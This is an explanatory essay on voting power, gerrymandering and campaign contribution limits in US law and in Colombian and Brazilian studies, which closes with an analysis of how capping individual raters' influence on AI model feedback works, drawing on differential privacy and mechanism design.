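Suppose a board's three members hold 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a measure needs 51 votes to pass. The Banzhaf index, named after the lawyer John Banzhaf, measures a member's power by counting the winning combinations that would fail without that member.

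| Winning combination | Total votes | Decisive members |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 49 | 99 | Both |
| 50 and 1 | 51 | Both |
| 50, 49 and 1 | 100 | Only the member with 50 |

The member with 50 votes is decisive three times and the other two members once each, so the largest member has 60% of the power and each of the others has 20%. The member with 49 votes has no more power than the member with one, because neither can win without the largest member, who needs only one of them to win.

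In the mid-1960s, six members of the board of Nassau County, near New York City, held 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, and a measure needed 58 to pass. Any two of the three largest members could pass a measure. Any one of them and the three smaller members together had at most 56 votes, so the smaller members could never change the outcome, even though one of them held 21 votes. The county later adopted a law that measured a member's voting power by "the mathematical possibility of his casting a decisive vote", according to *League of Women Voters of Nassau County v. Nassau County Board* on OpenJurist.

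The Supreme Court declined to use the Banzhaf method in *Board of Estimate v. Morris* (1989). New York City's Board of Estimate, which controlled land use and much of the budget, had three citywide officials with two votes each and five borough presidents with one vote each. Brooklyn's borough president therefore had the same single vote as Staten Island's, though Brooklyn had more than two million people and Staten Island had about 350,000. The Court's ordinary population test gave a deviation of about 78%, even after allowing for the citywide officials. The Banzhaf method gave 30.8% for matters outside the budget.

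The U.S. Supreme Court called the index theoretical and objected that it tends to ignore partisanship, race and voting habits. The index treats every combination of members as equally likely, but real politicians vote together in some combinations more often than others. If the members with 50 and 49 votes belong to the same party and always vote together, the member with one vote never affects the outcome, even though the index gives that member some power.

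The objection describes politics accurately, but equal population also ignores partisanship and voting habits. The Court accepted that omission when counting people but not when counting decisive votes. The population test does have a practical advantage, because two judges with the same census will get the same answer without assuming anything about how people vote.

### Equal districts with a chosen winner

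Members of a board can at least see how its votes are weighted, but the people who draw election districts can decide how useful a group's votes will be without giving anyone an unequal ballot. Suppose 500 voters are divided into five districts of 100 each, and one party has 200 supporters, or 40%. Under every map below, the total deviation is zero and a party wins a district with more than half of its votes.

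| Party's voters in each district | Seats won | Seats won if six supporters in each district switch sides |
|---|---|---|
| 40, 40, 40, 40, 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 70, 70, 20, 20, 20 | 2 | 2 |
| 55, 55, 55, 18, 17 | 3 | 0 |

Depending on how the districts are drawn, the same 200 voters can win none, two or three of the five seats. In the map that gives them three, the rival party has 300 supporters but wins only two seats. The map puts 165 of those supporters into two districts, where most of their votes are surplus, and spreads the other 135 across three districts, where they lose narrowly. Gerrymandering means drawing districts for advantage. Packing concentrates the other side's voters, and cracking divides them into losing minorities.

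To win the most seats with the fewest voters, a party must win them by small margins, so a modest change in opinion can reverse the result, as the last column shows. The map with two safe seats gives the party fewer seats, but it keeps them after the same change.

In *Karcher* the Court acknowledged that its rule "does little to prevent what is known as gerrymandering." New Jersey's map was gerrymandered even though its districts were nearly equal in population. The Rose Institute's *Karcher v. Daggett* calls it "blatantly drawn to favor the Democratic Party." The Court had already allowed some political line-drawing in *Gaffney v. Cummings* (1973), when it let Connecticut arrange districts so that each party's seats roughly matched its statewide support. Mapmakers can use the same techniques to produce a proportional result or prevent one. A developer that counted every rater equally would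 have similar freedom to shape the result, since it would still choose the questions and the groups.

### Why federal courts left partisan maps alone

In *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019) the Supreme Court decided, by five votes to four, that federal courts cannot hear claims of partisan gerrymandering. The case covered a congressional map drawn by Republicans in North Carolina and one drawn by Democrats in Maryland. A North Carolina legislator had openly said that he wanted ten Republican seats and three Democratic ones because he did not think eleven and two was possible. In 2016 Republicans won ten of North Carolina's thirteen seats with about 53% of the vote.

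Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, agreed that extreme gerrymandering can seem unjust but found no legal standard for deciding how much is too much. Fairness could mean seats in proportion to votes, more closely fought districts, or districts that keep communities together, and the Constitution provides no basis for choosing among them. Even a map drawn without partisan intent can favour one party, because a party whose supporters live mostly in cities will tend to win a few districts by huge margins. Roberts thought equal population was different because a court can check it by arithmetic. He wrote that equal votes do not entitle a party to influence in proportion to its support, and he left the problem to the states and Congress.

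Justice Elena Kagan replied for the four dissenters that the maps had "deprived citizens of the most fundamental of their constitutional rights" (quoted in Coriale, Kaplan and Kolliner, *Political Control Over Redistricting*, 2021). She argued that judges could assess maps without their own theory of fairness. They could have a computer draw thousands of maps that follow the state's declared criteria, such as compact districts and whole counties, and strike down a map that is far more partisan than nearly all of them. An expert had drawn 3,000 such maps for North Carolina, and every one would have elected at least one more Democrat than the real map. Kagan also objected that politicians elected from a rigged map are the least likely people to fix it, which is how Alabama's districts had lasted for sixty years.

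Her method answers the complaint that courts have nothing to measure, since a map outside the whole range of 3,000 alternatives is plainly unusual. Someone must still decide how far from the typical map is too far, but the Court had already made the same sort of judgement when it chose 10% for state legislatures.

Coriale and colleagues found that in the two decades before 2021, the effects of one party's control over redistricting were sizable but did not decide which party controlled Congress.

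### Race and party after *Callais*

Federal law still restricted some maps after *Rucho*. Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act forbids voting rules that discriminate by race, and for four decades courts had applied it to maps that split minority voters among many districts or packed them into a few. Even when districts have equal populations and every ballot has the same weight, Black voters can lose every seat if the state splits them among districts where white majorities vote the other way.

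Louisiana has six congressional districts, and about a third of its people are Black. In 2022 it adopted a map with one majority-Black district, and a federal court ordered a second, according to JURIST's *Divided Supreme Court affirms Louisiana gerrymander ruling*. The legislature's 2024 map added that district, which ran about 250 miles from Shreveport to Baton Rouge, a shape lawmakers chose to protect prominent Republican members of Congress. Another group of voters then sued, arguing that the new map sorted people by race.

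On 29 April 2026, in *Louisiana v. Callais*, the Supreme Court struck down Louisiana's 2024 map by six votes to three. Justice Samuel Alito's majority opinion held that the Voting Rights Act had not required a second majority-Black district, so the state had no sufficient reason to use race in drawing one. *The Supreme Court's Callais decision sets new framework for racial gerrymandering* (Bomboy, 2026) lists Alito's reasons for changing how courts apply Section 2 of the Act. He argued that social conditions had changed greatly, especially in the South, and that computers could produce alternative maps that balanced the races if that was possible. He also argued that race and party preference now often go together, and that people were presenting complaints about partisan maps as complaints about race.

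Voters who sue must now offer an alternative map, drawn without using race, that meets all of the state's legitimate goals, including partisan ones such as protecting incumbents. They must also show that party loyalty alone does not explain why racial groups vote differently. Section 2 applies only when the evidence strongly suggests that the state intended to give minority voters less opportunity because of their race.

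Kagan, again in dissent, wrote that a state could now "systematically dilute minority citizens' voting power" without legal consequence. She argued that the majority had restored the requirement to prove discriminatory intent, which Congress rejected in 1982 when it amended the law to cover discriminatory effects. Michael Gilbert, a law professor at the University of Virginia, told the Karsh Institute (2026) that it is very hard to prove that a whole legislature acted out of racism, even if it did.

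Alito's concern about disguised partisan claims has some merit, since Democrats gain seats when a southern state adds a majority-Black district. But the two rulings together leave a large gap, because *Rucho* bars federal courts from hearing complaints about partisan maps, and *Callais* lets a state answer a complaint about race by citing its partisan goals. Where most Black voters support Democrats and most white voters support Republicans, a map that splits Democrats among districts to weaken their vote will usually split Black voters too.

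### The 2025 and 2026 maps

States normally redraw congressional districts once a decade, after the census. In the summer of 2025 President Donald Trump urged Texas Republicans to do it early to protect the party's narrow House majority, and California's Democrats responded with a new map that voters approved that November. WSFL's *Why 2025 became the year of mid-decade redistricting* (2025) counted six states with new maps by the end of the year, although Ohio and Utah had been legally required to redraw theirs. After *Callais*, Louisiana, Alabama, Tennessee and Florida adopted new maps, and Florida's legislature voted for its map on the day of the ruling.

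By June 2026, Republicans hoped to gain up to 16 seats from these changes and Democrats up to six, according to WTOP News' *Republicans won the redistricting battle* (2026). About two in five Americans lived in states with new districts. The table compares those hopes with the results as of 4 November, the day after the election, from The Pulse of NH's *Who won the redistricting war?*

| State | Party the new map favoured | Seats it hoped to gain | Position on 4 November 2026 |
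|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Republican | 5 | Gained 1 |
| Florida | Republican | 4 | Gained none, 1 undecided |
| Ohio | Republican | 2 | Gained none |
| Alabama | Republican | 1 | Gained none |
| Tennessee | Republican | 1 | Gained 1 |
| Louisiana | Republican | 1 | Undecided |
| North Carolina | Republican | 1 | Undecided |
| Missouri | Republican | 1 | Courts kept the map out of use |
| California | Democratic | 5 | Gained 5 |
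| Utah | Democratic | 1 | Gained 1 |

Republicans had won two of the 15 seats they targeted under maps in use, and Democrats had won all six of theirs. CBS News' *Did Republican efforts to redistrict the House turn into a dummymander?* reports that Democrats also took control of the House, with an estimated 251 to 268 of its 435 seats. A "dummymander" is a gerrymander that ends up helping the other party, and the table of 500 voters shows how one happens. Texas Republicans had relied on Trump's 2024 gains in South Texas, but many of the seats they targeted stayed Democratic when opinion moved against their party.

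Despite these results, drawing districts could have decided control of the House in a closer year. The Republican majority before the election was only about five seats, and a net gain of ten had seemed possible in June. Some of the new districts were lopsided. In Utah, where a judge had rejected the legislature's map and imposed another, the Democrat won the new Salt Lake City district by 47 points.

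Other maps failed mostly because of state law and state politicians. The Virginia Supreme Court threw out a map, approved by voters in April 2026, that could have given Democrats up to four more seats. State senators in Indiana and South Carolina rejected Republican maps despite pressure from their own party, and Maryland's Senate did the same with a Democratic map.

These restraints can weaken quickly. On election day, Maryland's voters approved by 20 points a measure removing the state constitution's requirement that congressional districts be compact and connected, clearing the way for Democrats to redraw the state's only Republican seat. Soon after *Callais*, Ballotpedia's *U.S. Supreme Court decides prominent redistricting case* reported that the political news site The Downballot had identified 12 districts in eight Southern states that Republicans could try to redraw. Some of those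 states may act before the 2028 elections.

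## Contribution limits: the rules, the court rulings and the measured effects

Unlike the equal-district rule, which binds states, contribution limits bind the people who pay for campaigns. Congress set the first version of the current US limits in 1974. The Supreme Court has upheld the central one, a maximum on what one person may give one candidate, but has struck down several related rules. Most recently, in June 2026, it struck down the caps on what parties may spend in coordination with their candidates, in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026), or *NRSC v. FEC*. The judges argued mostly about principle and had little evidence of what limits do in practice. Some of the most careful studies of those effects come from Colombia and Brazil.

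### Who may give, and how much

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) administers these rules. The FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025) gives the figures for the cycle that ended with the election of 3 November 2026:

| Recipient | Limit for an individual | Limit for a multicandidate PAC |
|---|---|---|
| A candidate | $3,500 per election | $5,000 per election |
| A PAC | $5,000 a year | $5,000 a year |
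| A party's state and local committees, combined | $10,000 a year | $5,000 a year |
| A national party committee | $44,300 a year | $15,000 a year |
| A national party's account for conventions, legal disputes or buildings | $132,900 a year | $45,000 a year |

The primary and the general election count separately, so one person could give a candidate $7,000 in all. A political action committee, or PAC, collects money from many people and passes it on to campaigns. A PAC has the same limits as an individual until it qualifies as multicandidate, which requires supporting at least five federal candidates and meeting a few other tests. The campaign lawyers Johnson and Pardue write in *How to Win Elections and Influence Politicians* that Congress has barred corporations from giving to federal candidates since 1907. But corporations may give any amount to a super PAC, which cannot pass the money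 to candidates.

Only some of these limits rise with inflation. State and Federal Communications' *U.S. Federal Political Contribution Limits Increase for 2025-2026 Election Cycle* explains that the Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act of 2002 requires the FEC to adjust certain limits every two years. The last adjustment raised the candidate limit from $3,300 to $3,500 and the national party committee limit from $41,300 to $44,300, according to Inside Political Law's *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025). The $5,000 limit for multicandidate PACs is not indexed, so it buys less every year. Congress set the candidate limit at $1,000 per election in 1974, and consumer prices have risen more than sixfold since then, so even the indexed $3,500 buys only a little over half as much as the original limit did.

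The limit applies to what one donor gives one candidate, and nothing caps a donor's total across all candidates. A donor could legally give $7,000 to one candidate in each of the 435 House districts, for a total of just over $3 million. A cap on ratings could have the same gap. If a developer limited how often one person could rate answers about a single subject, someone with enough time could still reach the limit on every subject.

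Other rules stop donors from passing money to a candidate indirectly. Under the earmarking rule, money that a donor sends through a party or committee and directs to a named candidate counts as a gift to that candidate. The rule covers any "designation, instruction, or encumbrance" on the money. The law also treats a donor's spending as a gift if the donor coordinates it with the campaign. Parties and candidates must publish what they receive and spend.

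### Why the Court allows caps on gifts but not on spending

Congress wrote the 1974 limits after scandals in Richard Nixon's re-election campaign. The Senate Watergate Committee reported that, in one case, Nixon told aides to have dairy producers reaffirm a $2 million pledge to his campaign before the government announced higher milk subsidies. The new law capped contributions, campaign spending, candidates' spending from their own pockets, and independent spending by anyone else.

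*Buckley* (1976) kept the cap on contributions and removed the caps on spending. The justices weighed how much each rule restricted speech against how much corruption it prevented. They thought a spending cap restricted speech severely, because nearly every way of reaching a mass audience costs money. A campaign with less to spend covers fewer issues, in less depth, for fewer people. The law limited a private citizen to $1,000 of independent spending on a candidate, so buying a quarter-page advertisement in a big-city newspaper would have been a crime.

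The justices saw gifts to candidates differently from spending. They reasoned that a gift expresses only general support, and that the message hardly changes whether the donor gives $100 or $10,000. A donor who reaches the limit can still speak, volunteer and join groups. The justices also saw a greater danger of corruption in gifts. An independent advertisement is harder to trade for a favour, because a candidate who had no say in it may find it useless or even harmful.

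The Court at first left open whether independent spending could corrupt, writing that it did "not presently appear" to threaten corruption. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Court held as a matter of law that independent spending does not corrupt. Ferguson and Lee (2016), in *Developing Empirical Evidence for Campaign Finance Cases*, criticize that ruling because the Court had almost no factual record to support it.

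*Buckley*'s division between contributions and spending gives wealthy candidates an advantage. A candidate can put $1 million of their own money into a campaign in a day, while a rival without a fortune needs at least 143 donors giving $7,000 each. Johnson and Pardue, one of whom works for the Republican Party's Senate committee, argue that the limits favour candidates who fund themselves and make the others spend their time raising money. This is a good objection to capping contributions alone, but it is weaker in a country that also caps what candidates spend.

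Opponents of contribution limits also argue that the Nixon scandals didn't justify such limits, since much of the conduct was already illegal and several people involved went to prison. But to prove bribery, a prosecutor has to show that money was given in return for a decision. A contribution limit makes a large gift illegal whatever the motive, and an accountant can detect a breach from the records if the donor gave openly.

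### Corruption comes to mean a direct exchange

For about thirty years after *Buckley*, the Court understood corruption broadly. In 2000 it upheld Missouri's fairly low limits because of the threat from "politicians too compliant with the wishes of large contributors". In *Colorado II* (2001), it upheld the caps on parties' coordinated spending partly because donors might gain undue influence over officeholders. Vermont's were the first contribution limits it struck down, in *Randall v. Sorrell* (2006). They allowed gifts of only $200 to $400 per two-year cycle, depending on the office, and the Court thought they would keep challengers from competing.

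In *McCutcheon v. FEC* (2014), the Supreme Court voted five to four to remove the federal cap on a donor's total giving to candidates, parties and PACs, which was $123,200 for 2013 and 2014. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that Congress may act only against quid pro quo corruption, the direct exchange of an official act for money. Gratitude towards donors and donors' access to politicians no longer counted as corruption. He argued that if a donor could give the maximum to nine candidates without corrupting any of them, it was hard to see why a tenth would be different.

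The government had defended the total cap as a way to stop donors from sending large sums to one candidate through many committees, for instance by writing a $500,000 cheque to a fund that the candidate shared with the national party and most of its state parties. Roberts's opinion called this "divorced from reality". By 2024 Kamala Harris had such a fund with 50 state party committees and Donald Trump had one with 48, and each fund received cheques from several donors who gave the legal maximum to every party committee in it. The opinion was wrong about how donors would behave, though what the parties could do for the candidate with this money still depended on the caps on coordinated spending.

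In *FEC v. Ted Cruz for Senate* (2022) the Court applied its narrower definition of corruption to loans. Campaigns can use gifts received after an election to repay a candidate's loans, and Congress had limited such repayments to $250,000. Cruz lent his 2018 campaign $260,000 and sued over the last $10,000. Six justices sided with him, reasoning that each late gift was still subject to the ordinary limit and that the government had shown no case of a corrupt bargain over a loan. Justice Elena Kagan answered that late donors know who has won and that their money goes to the winner personally. "The politician is happy; the donors are happy," she wrote, and the only loser was the public, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court sides with Sen. Ted Cruz in campaign finance case* (2022).

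Kagan's distinction between early and late gifts is convincing. An early gift pays for advertisements that may persuade voters, but a late gift that repays a loan funds no additional speech and benefits the officeholder personally. However, the amounts were small, and the ruling did not change the main contribution limit.

### *NRSC v. FEC*

In 1996 the Court ruled that parties may spend without limit if they do so independently of their candidates. Federal law capped what a party spent in coordination with a candidate, for example on an advertisement that the campaign had designed. In 2026 the cap for a national party was between $65,300 and $130,600 for a House candidate and between $130,600 and about $4.1 million for a Senate candidate, depending on the state. The caps existed to stop donors from giving a party large sums that it would then spend for one candidate.

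Two Republican party committees, JD Vance and a congressman sued in 2022 over the limits on coordinated party expenditures. The appeals court upheld the limits because it had to follow the Supreme Court's earlier ruling in *Colorado II*, according to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026). By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the federal government agreed with the challengers, so the justices appointed a lawyer to defend the law. On 30 June 2026 they struck down the limits by six votes to three and overruled *Colorado II*.

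Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion accepts that the government may stop people from evading the limit on gifts to candidates, but holds that the limit itself, the earmarking rule and public disclosure together prevent evasion well enough. A donor who tells the party to spend money on a particular candidate breaks the earmarking rule if the amount exceeds the limit. The majority does not consider it evasion when a donor merely hopes for this, because the party decides where the money goes and may prefer a closer race elsewhere. Disclosure helps officials spot suspicious gifts, and the internet has made the records easy to search.

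The majority also relied on the experience of the states, most of which place few limits on parties coordinating with candidates, with no known corruption as a result. It worried that the old caps had weakened parties relative to outside groups. PACs raised more than $15.7 billion in the 2024 cycle, while parties raised $2.7 billion.

Kagan's dissent explains how money can reach a candidate without the donor earmarking it. A donor writes one cheque to a fund that the candidate shares with the party. It covers $7,000 for the candidate, $44,300 for the national party and $10,000 for each of 50 state parties. The total is $551,300, about 79 times the $7,000 candidate limit. Most state parties then pass their share to the national party, often within a day or two. Once the caps are gone, the national party can spend the money on the candidate's advertising, polling, rent or catering.

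In one example she cites from the case record, a campaign made an advertisement by itself and sent the party the bill, and the party replied, "Received. Will process." She also quotes the Court's statement in *Buckley* that corruption was inherent in a system of unlimited gifts even if donors disclosed everything. In a brief to the Court, the watchdog group CREW (2025) had listed gifts to parties that were apparently meant for particular candidates, including $500,000 "for the reelection of Rob Portman", an Ohio senator.

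Kagan has the stronger argument about earmarking, because the rule applies when a donor gives instructions and the donor in her example gives none. The majority's answer works only if the party is really free to spend the money elsewhere. The party probably is free to do so when the candidate is in a safe House seat. But in a presidential race, it has one nominee, whom it badly wants to elect and who helped raise the money.

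The evidence from the states is also weaker than the majority suggests. Politicians and donors who make a bargain have good reason to hide it, so the absence of known cases proves little unless somebody has compared lists of donors with lists of official favours.

The ruling did not change the rule for individuals and outside groups, so money they spend in coordination with a candidate still counts as a contribution. The better-funded Republican committees benefited first. Campaigns & Elections' *Supreme Court Strikes Down Campaign Finance Limits* quotes a memo from the Republican Senate committee that called the practical impact "asymmetric" and advised campaigns to let the committee pay for polling and data work.

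### Donors and public contracts in Colombia

In Colombia, researchers can see which campaign donors later got public work, because public databases list donors and government contractors under the same national identity numbers. This comparison is missing in the American states. In *Do Campaign Contribution Limits Curb the Influence of Money in Politics?*, Gulzar, Rueda and Ruiz (2020) used these records to study the 2011 mayoral elections.

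A mayor in a small Colombian town can repay a supporter in many ways. In Amalfi, one donor gave the winning candidate about $3,000, or 22% of the campaign's revenue. The donor later signed 86 contracts with the municipality, worth more than half a million dollars, and won only five of them through competitive tender.

To test whether this was typical, Gulzar and colleagues first looked at close elections. Candidates who barely win resemble candidates who barely lose, so their donors should get about as many contracts unless mayors favour their own donors. Donors to the winner got an average of 3.3 more contracts than donors to the runner-up.

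The second test concerned the limits. Colombia caps the total that a mayoral campaign may raise and spend, based on the number of registered voters. At 25,000 voters, the cap jumped from 58 million to 110 million pesos (about $17,000 to $32,000). One donor may give at most a tenth of the cap, so the largest legal gift also nearly doubled. A town with 24,900 voters is much like one with 25,100, so a sudden difference between towns on either side of the line is probably an effect of the limits. This method is called a regression discontinuity design.

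In towns just above the line, where the limits were looser:

- The average gift to the winning campaign more than doubled.
- The winner's two biggest donors each supplied a share of its money that was 13 percentage points higher, while the other donors gave about the same as before.
- Each of the winner's donors got about 3.4 more contracts.
- Small contracts, which the mayor can award with little oversight, were worth 66% more to donors by the researchers' estimate.
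- Donors' contracts were 7.4 percentage points more likely to run over budget.

The budget overruns make it less likely that donors were simply better contractors, because then their work should have gone at least as well under looser limits. Gulzar and colleagues found no sign that looser limits changed the kind of person who became mayor or made elections less competitive. They concluded that richer donors had gained influence because poorer ones couldn't match their gifts. An AI developer could look for the same pattern in ratings by measuring the share of feedback that comes from its busiest raters before and after a change in the cap.

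The size of the effect is uncertain. The estimated increase of 3.4 contracts per donor is about 12 times the baseline of 0.28, and a few donors with dozens of contracts each could account for much of it. The estimated increase in the total value of all contracts was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Donors in towns with tight limits may also have hidden more of their gifts, although the researchers' checks suggested that this did not explain the results.

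The study also compares a stricter limit with a looser one, in towns of about 25,000 voters where donors are mostly local business owners and parties matter little. The caps on individual gifts, total fundraising and spending all changed at the same threshold, so the study cannot separate their effects. It does show that a limit can reduce what donors get in return. Gulzar and colleagues published the study in the *American Journal of Political Science* in 2022 with the same main conclusions.

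### Caps on spending in Brazil and Canada

Brazil changed its rules in 2015, after an investigation into the state oil company Petrobras found that politicians had diverted public money to their campaigns. The supreme court banned corporate donations, and Congress capped spending. A candidate for mayor could spend up to 100,000 reais (about $30,000) or 70% of the most any candidate in the town had spent at the previous election, whichever was greater.

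An oddity in the inflation adjustment created a natural experiment. Under the 70% rule, a town's cap was 100,000 reais before inflation if its previous top spender had spent about 142,858. The government adjusted caps for one year of inflation below that point and for four years above it. Towns just below and just above it therefore had caps of about 108,000 and 134,000 reais, even though their previous top spenders had spent almost the same amount.

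Avis, Ferraz and colleagues (2017), in *Money and Politics*, compared such towns at the 2016 elections. The lower cap drew about 9% more candidates, or roughly one extra for every four towns. The average candidate was 40% less wealthy, judging by declared assets, and sitting mayors were 11 percentage points less likely to win re-election. The winners were also less wealthy and spent less of their own money.

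The researchers then built a model of candidates' decisions to work out why incumbents did worse. They estimated that halving the cap from 100,000 to 50,000 reais would reduce an incumbent's vote share by six percentage points. About half of that loss would occur even with no new rivals, because incumbents raise money more easily, so a cap hurts them more. The rest would come from new candidates entering the race. Unlike the comparison of towns on either side of the line, these figures depend on the model's assumptions.

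The Brazilian results support Rawls's argument that a poor citizen should have a fair chance of reaching office. But they concern a spending cap, which *Buckley* forbids in the United States, and such a cap is more workable in Brazil, where candidates get free television and radio time and PACs do not exist. The results also come from one election, held just after a ban on corporate money. Avis and colleagues, who published the final version of the study in 2022, did not measure whether the poorer candidates governed better.

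Canada has limited both contributions and spending for much longer. Individuals may give only a fixed amount each year, corporations and unions may give nothing, and parties and candidates have spending ceilings. Avis and colleagues reported in 2017 that a party could spend 73.5 cents for each voter in the districts where it ran, so a district of 100,000 voters added $73,500 to its national allowance. Rich candidates and parties with large surpluses face the same ceilings as their rivals. A study of Canadian federal elections found that higher spending limits were associated with higher spending by incumbents, fewer candidates and lower turnout.

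### Competition in the American states

American states set their own contribution limits for state elections, and some have none, so researchers can compare states. An analysis of state assembly elections from 1980 to 2001 found that limits narrowed the winner's margin and may have brought in more candidates. The limits narrowed margins less for the incumbents who had passed them than for later incumbents, as one would expect if legislators chose limits that did little to threaten their own seats.

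In the Vermont case, an expert for the side contesting the law calculated from the state's 1998 legislative races that the new limits would have cut Republican challengers' funds in competitive districts by between 18% and 53%. The state's expert found small effects on the average race, but Justice Stephen Breyer's controlling opinion gave more weight to the close ones. Vanberg's data on House races also suggest that tight limits could hurt challengers, since those who relied more on larger gifts did better.

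These findings may be compatible. A moderate limit takes money mainly from incumbents, who have the most large donors, whereas a very low one may leave a newcomer unable to pay for a campaign. Vermont's limits were among the lowest in the country. Nobody has established how low a limit must be before it starts to help incumbents instead of hurting them, and Ferguson and Lee wrote in 2016 that the effects of many campaign finance rules on incumbents were still unknown.

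The American evidence on whether limits reduce corruption is even weaker. The Institute for Free Speech, which campaigns against limits, points out that states with high limits or none tend to have lower corruption rates, and that five of the ten best-governed states in a *U.S. News* ranking let individuals give unlimited amounts. This comparison cannot show that limits are useless, because a state with little corruption has less reason to pass them.

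The group also cites research that found no significant effect of contributions on legislation. Gulzar and colleagues explain that such effects are hard to detect because a vote in a legislature helps thousands of people at once, so nobody can easily tell whether it was meant for a donor, and because donors may exert their influence while a committee is still drafting the bill. A municipal contract is easier to link to a donor because it has a single named recipient.

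None of these studies measures the effect of the $3,500 federal limit. That limit applies to every candidate for Congress and the presidency at once, so there is no similar group of federal candidates without a limit to compare them with.

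## Caps on feedback to an AI model: what they guarantee

A developer that averages people's ratings can calculate, before collecting any, the largest effect one person could have. Campaign law offers no guarantee that precise. A contribution limit caps what a donor gives, but researchers need years of records to estimate what the donor still gets in return. The developer's guarantee, however, depends on conditions that real training often fails to meet.

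### Ten thousand raters and one disputed behaviour

Suppose 10,000 people rate how often a model should share an opinion on abortion when a user asks for one, from −1 (never) to 1 (always), and the developer sets the behaviour by the average. The largest change one person can make to their rating is from −1 to 1, which moves the average by 2/10,000, or 0.0002, whatever the other 9,999 people report.

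The reward for lying also depends on how much a person cares. Let L be the most that someone's benefit can change for each unit the average moves. Then

gain from misreporting ≤ L × 2/10,000 = 2L/10,000

If a person's benefit rises linearly from 0 points when the average is −1 to 100 points when it is 1, then L is 50 and lying can gain them at most 0.01 points. The rule is therefore approximately incentive compatible, because each rating is capped and there are many raters.

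Each person still has a tiny incentive to exaggerate, and thousands of people may act on it at once. Suppose 6,000 people want the result to be 0.2 and 4,000 want it to be −0.2, on a scale from −1 to 1. If everyone is honest, the average is 0.04. If everyone exaggerates as far as the scale allows, the average is 0.2, which is what the larger group wanted. This happens without any coordination, and no one person moves the result by more than 0.0002.

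The developer could remove this incentive by using the median, the 5,000th rating counting from the lowest. Honest ratings would then give 0.2 straight away. Exaggeration would gain nothing, because raising a rating that is already above the median does not move the median. But the median does not cap influence. If 4,999 people report −1 and 5,000 report 1, the last person can move the result from −1 to 1, a change 10,000 times the largest anyone can make to the average.

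Limiting the size of each rating achieves little if people can submit as many as they like. If one person submits 300 ratings and the other 9,999 submit one each, that person can move the average by 600/10,299, or about 0.058, roughly 291 times the original maximum of 0.0002. If 100 people submit 300 each, 1% of the raters supply 75% of the ratings. The developer can restore the original limit by averaging each person's ratings, then averaging across people. This requires knowing which ratings came from the same person, so it fails if people use fake accounts.

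The bound on gains also requires L to be modest, and often it isn't. Suppose the model must either share opinions or refuse, and the developer chooses sharing whenever the average is above zero. One person can then reverse the decision for everybody by moving the average from −0.0001 to 0.0001. The cap still limits each person's influence over the average, but not over the model.

### Adding chance to the decision

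A developer can make a sharp yes-or-no rule safer by adding randomness to it. The mathematics comes from differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics without exposing anyone's data. Dwork and Roth (2014) explain in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* that a differentially private procedure is about equally likely to produce any given result whether or not it uses one person's data. A number, ε, sets how close the two probabilities must be. A smaller ε protects people better but makes the results less accurate.

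In 2007 the computer scientists McSherry and Talwar, in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, pointed out that a person who can barely affect the result also has little reason to lie. If everyone else's reports stay the same, then for any two reports a person could make,

expected benefit from one report ≤ e^ε × expected benefit from the other

With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.105, so someone whose honest rating gives an expected benefit of 50 points cannot raise it above about 55.3 by lying. *Differential Privacy in Game Theory and Mechanism Design* (2014), a set of lecture notes, gives a short proof. An expected benefit is the sum of each outcome's benefit multiplied by its probability. If lying cannot raise any probability by more than 10.5%, it cannot raise the sum by more than 10.5% either, provided that no benefit is negative.

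McSherry and Talwar also gave a method for choosing among options, the exponential mechanism, which makes options with better scores exponentially more likely. For the abortion question with ε = 0.1, one version is

P(share opinions) = 1 / (1 + e^(−S/20))

where S is the sum of all the ratings. One person can change S by at most 2, which multiplies the odds of sharing by at most e^0.1. The cost of this protection depends heavily on how many people rate.

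| Raters | Average rating | Chance that the model shares opinions |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 99.3% |
| 50 | 0.01 | 50.6% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 77.7% |
| 50 | 1 (everyone says "always") | 92.4% |

With 10,000 raters, even a slight majority would almost always determine what the developer does. With 50, the developer would do the opposite of what every rater wanted about one time in 13. A developer could therefore accept the cap for a widely spoken language but find it unacceptable for one with few speakers.

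*Privacy and Mechanism Design* (Pai and Roth, 2013) describes advantages of this guarantee over ordinary incentive compatibility. The guarantee weakens gradually when people collude, since k people acting together can change an expected benefit by a factor of at most e^(kε), or about 2.7 for ten people when ε = 0.1. It also weakens predictably with repeated use. If a developer used the same people's ratings in twelve monthly updates, each with ε = 0.1, each person's limit for the whole year would be a factor of e^1.2, or about 3.3.

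Pai and Roth also note that if no report changes a person's benefit much, a random report is nearly as good as an honest one. Raters then have no selfish reason to read the answers carefully. The problem shrinks when a report has consequences for the person who made it, as when a bidder must buy at any price up to their bid. A developer could get a similar effect by also using each person's ratings to adjust the version of the model that person uses.

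### The price of making lies pointless

A reward model uses comparisons of answers to estimate how much raters value each feature of an answer. This gives a dishonest rater more ways to manipulate the result than averaging opinions about one behaviour would. An example by Kleine Buening and colleagues has two raters and two features, which could be warmth and brevity. The first rater cares only about warmth and the second only about brevity. Answer A has 0.5 units of each, while answer B has 0.75 units of warmth and no brevity.

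If both raters are honest, A has a total value of 1 and B has 0.75, so a method that maximizes total benefit chooses A. If the first rater pretends to dislike brevity as strongly as they like warmth, the reported total for A falls to 0.5 and B wins. The first rater's benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the second rater's falls from 0.5 to 0. The first rater never claimed a stronger preference than the second, so a limit on the strength of each rater's views would not have stopped this. With many raters, each would change the estimated values less, but choosing the best answer is another yes-or-no rule, so one rater could still flip a close contest.

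The developer could insist on a training method under which raters never gain by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that such a method may deliver only 1/k of the best possible benefit to k raters. Their proof treats training as an election in which the raters are voters, the possible answers are candidates, and the trained model's answer is the winner. If raters can't gain by lying in training, voters can't gain by lying in the election. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem then implies that either one fixed voter always decides the winner or only two fixed candidates can win.

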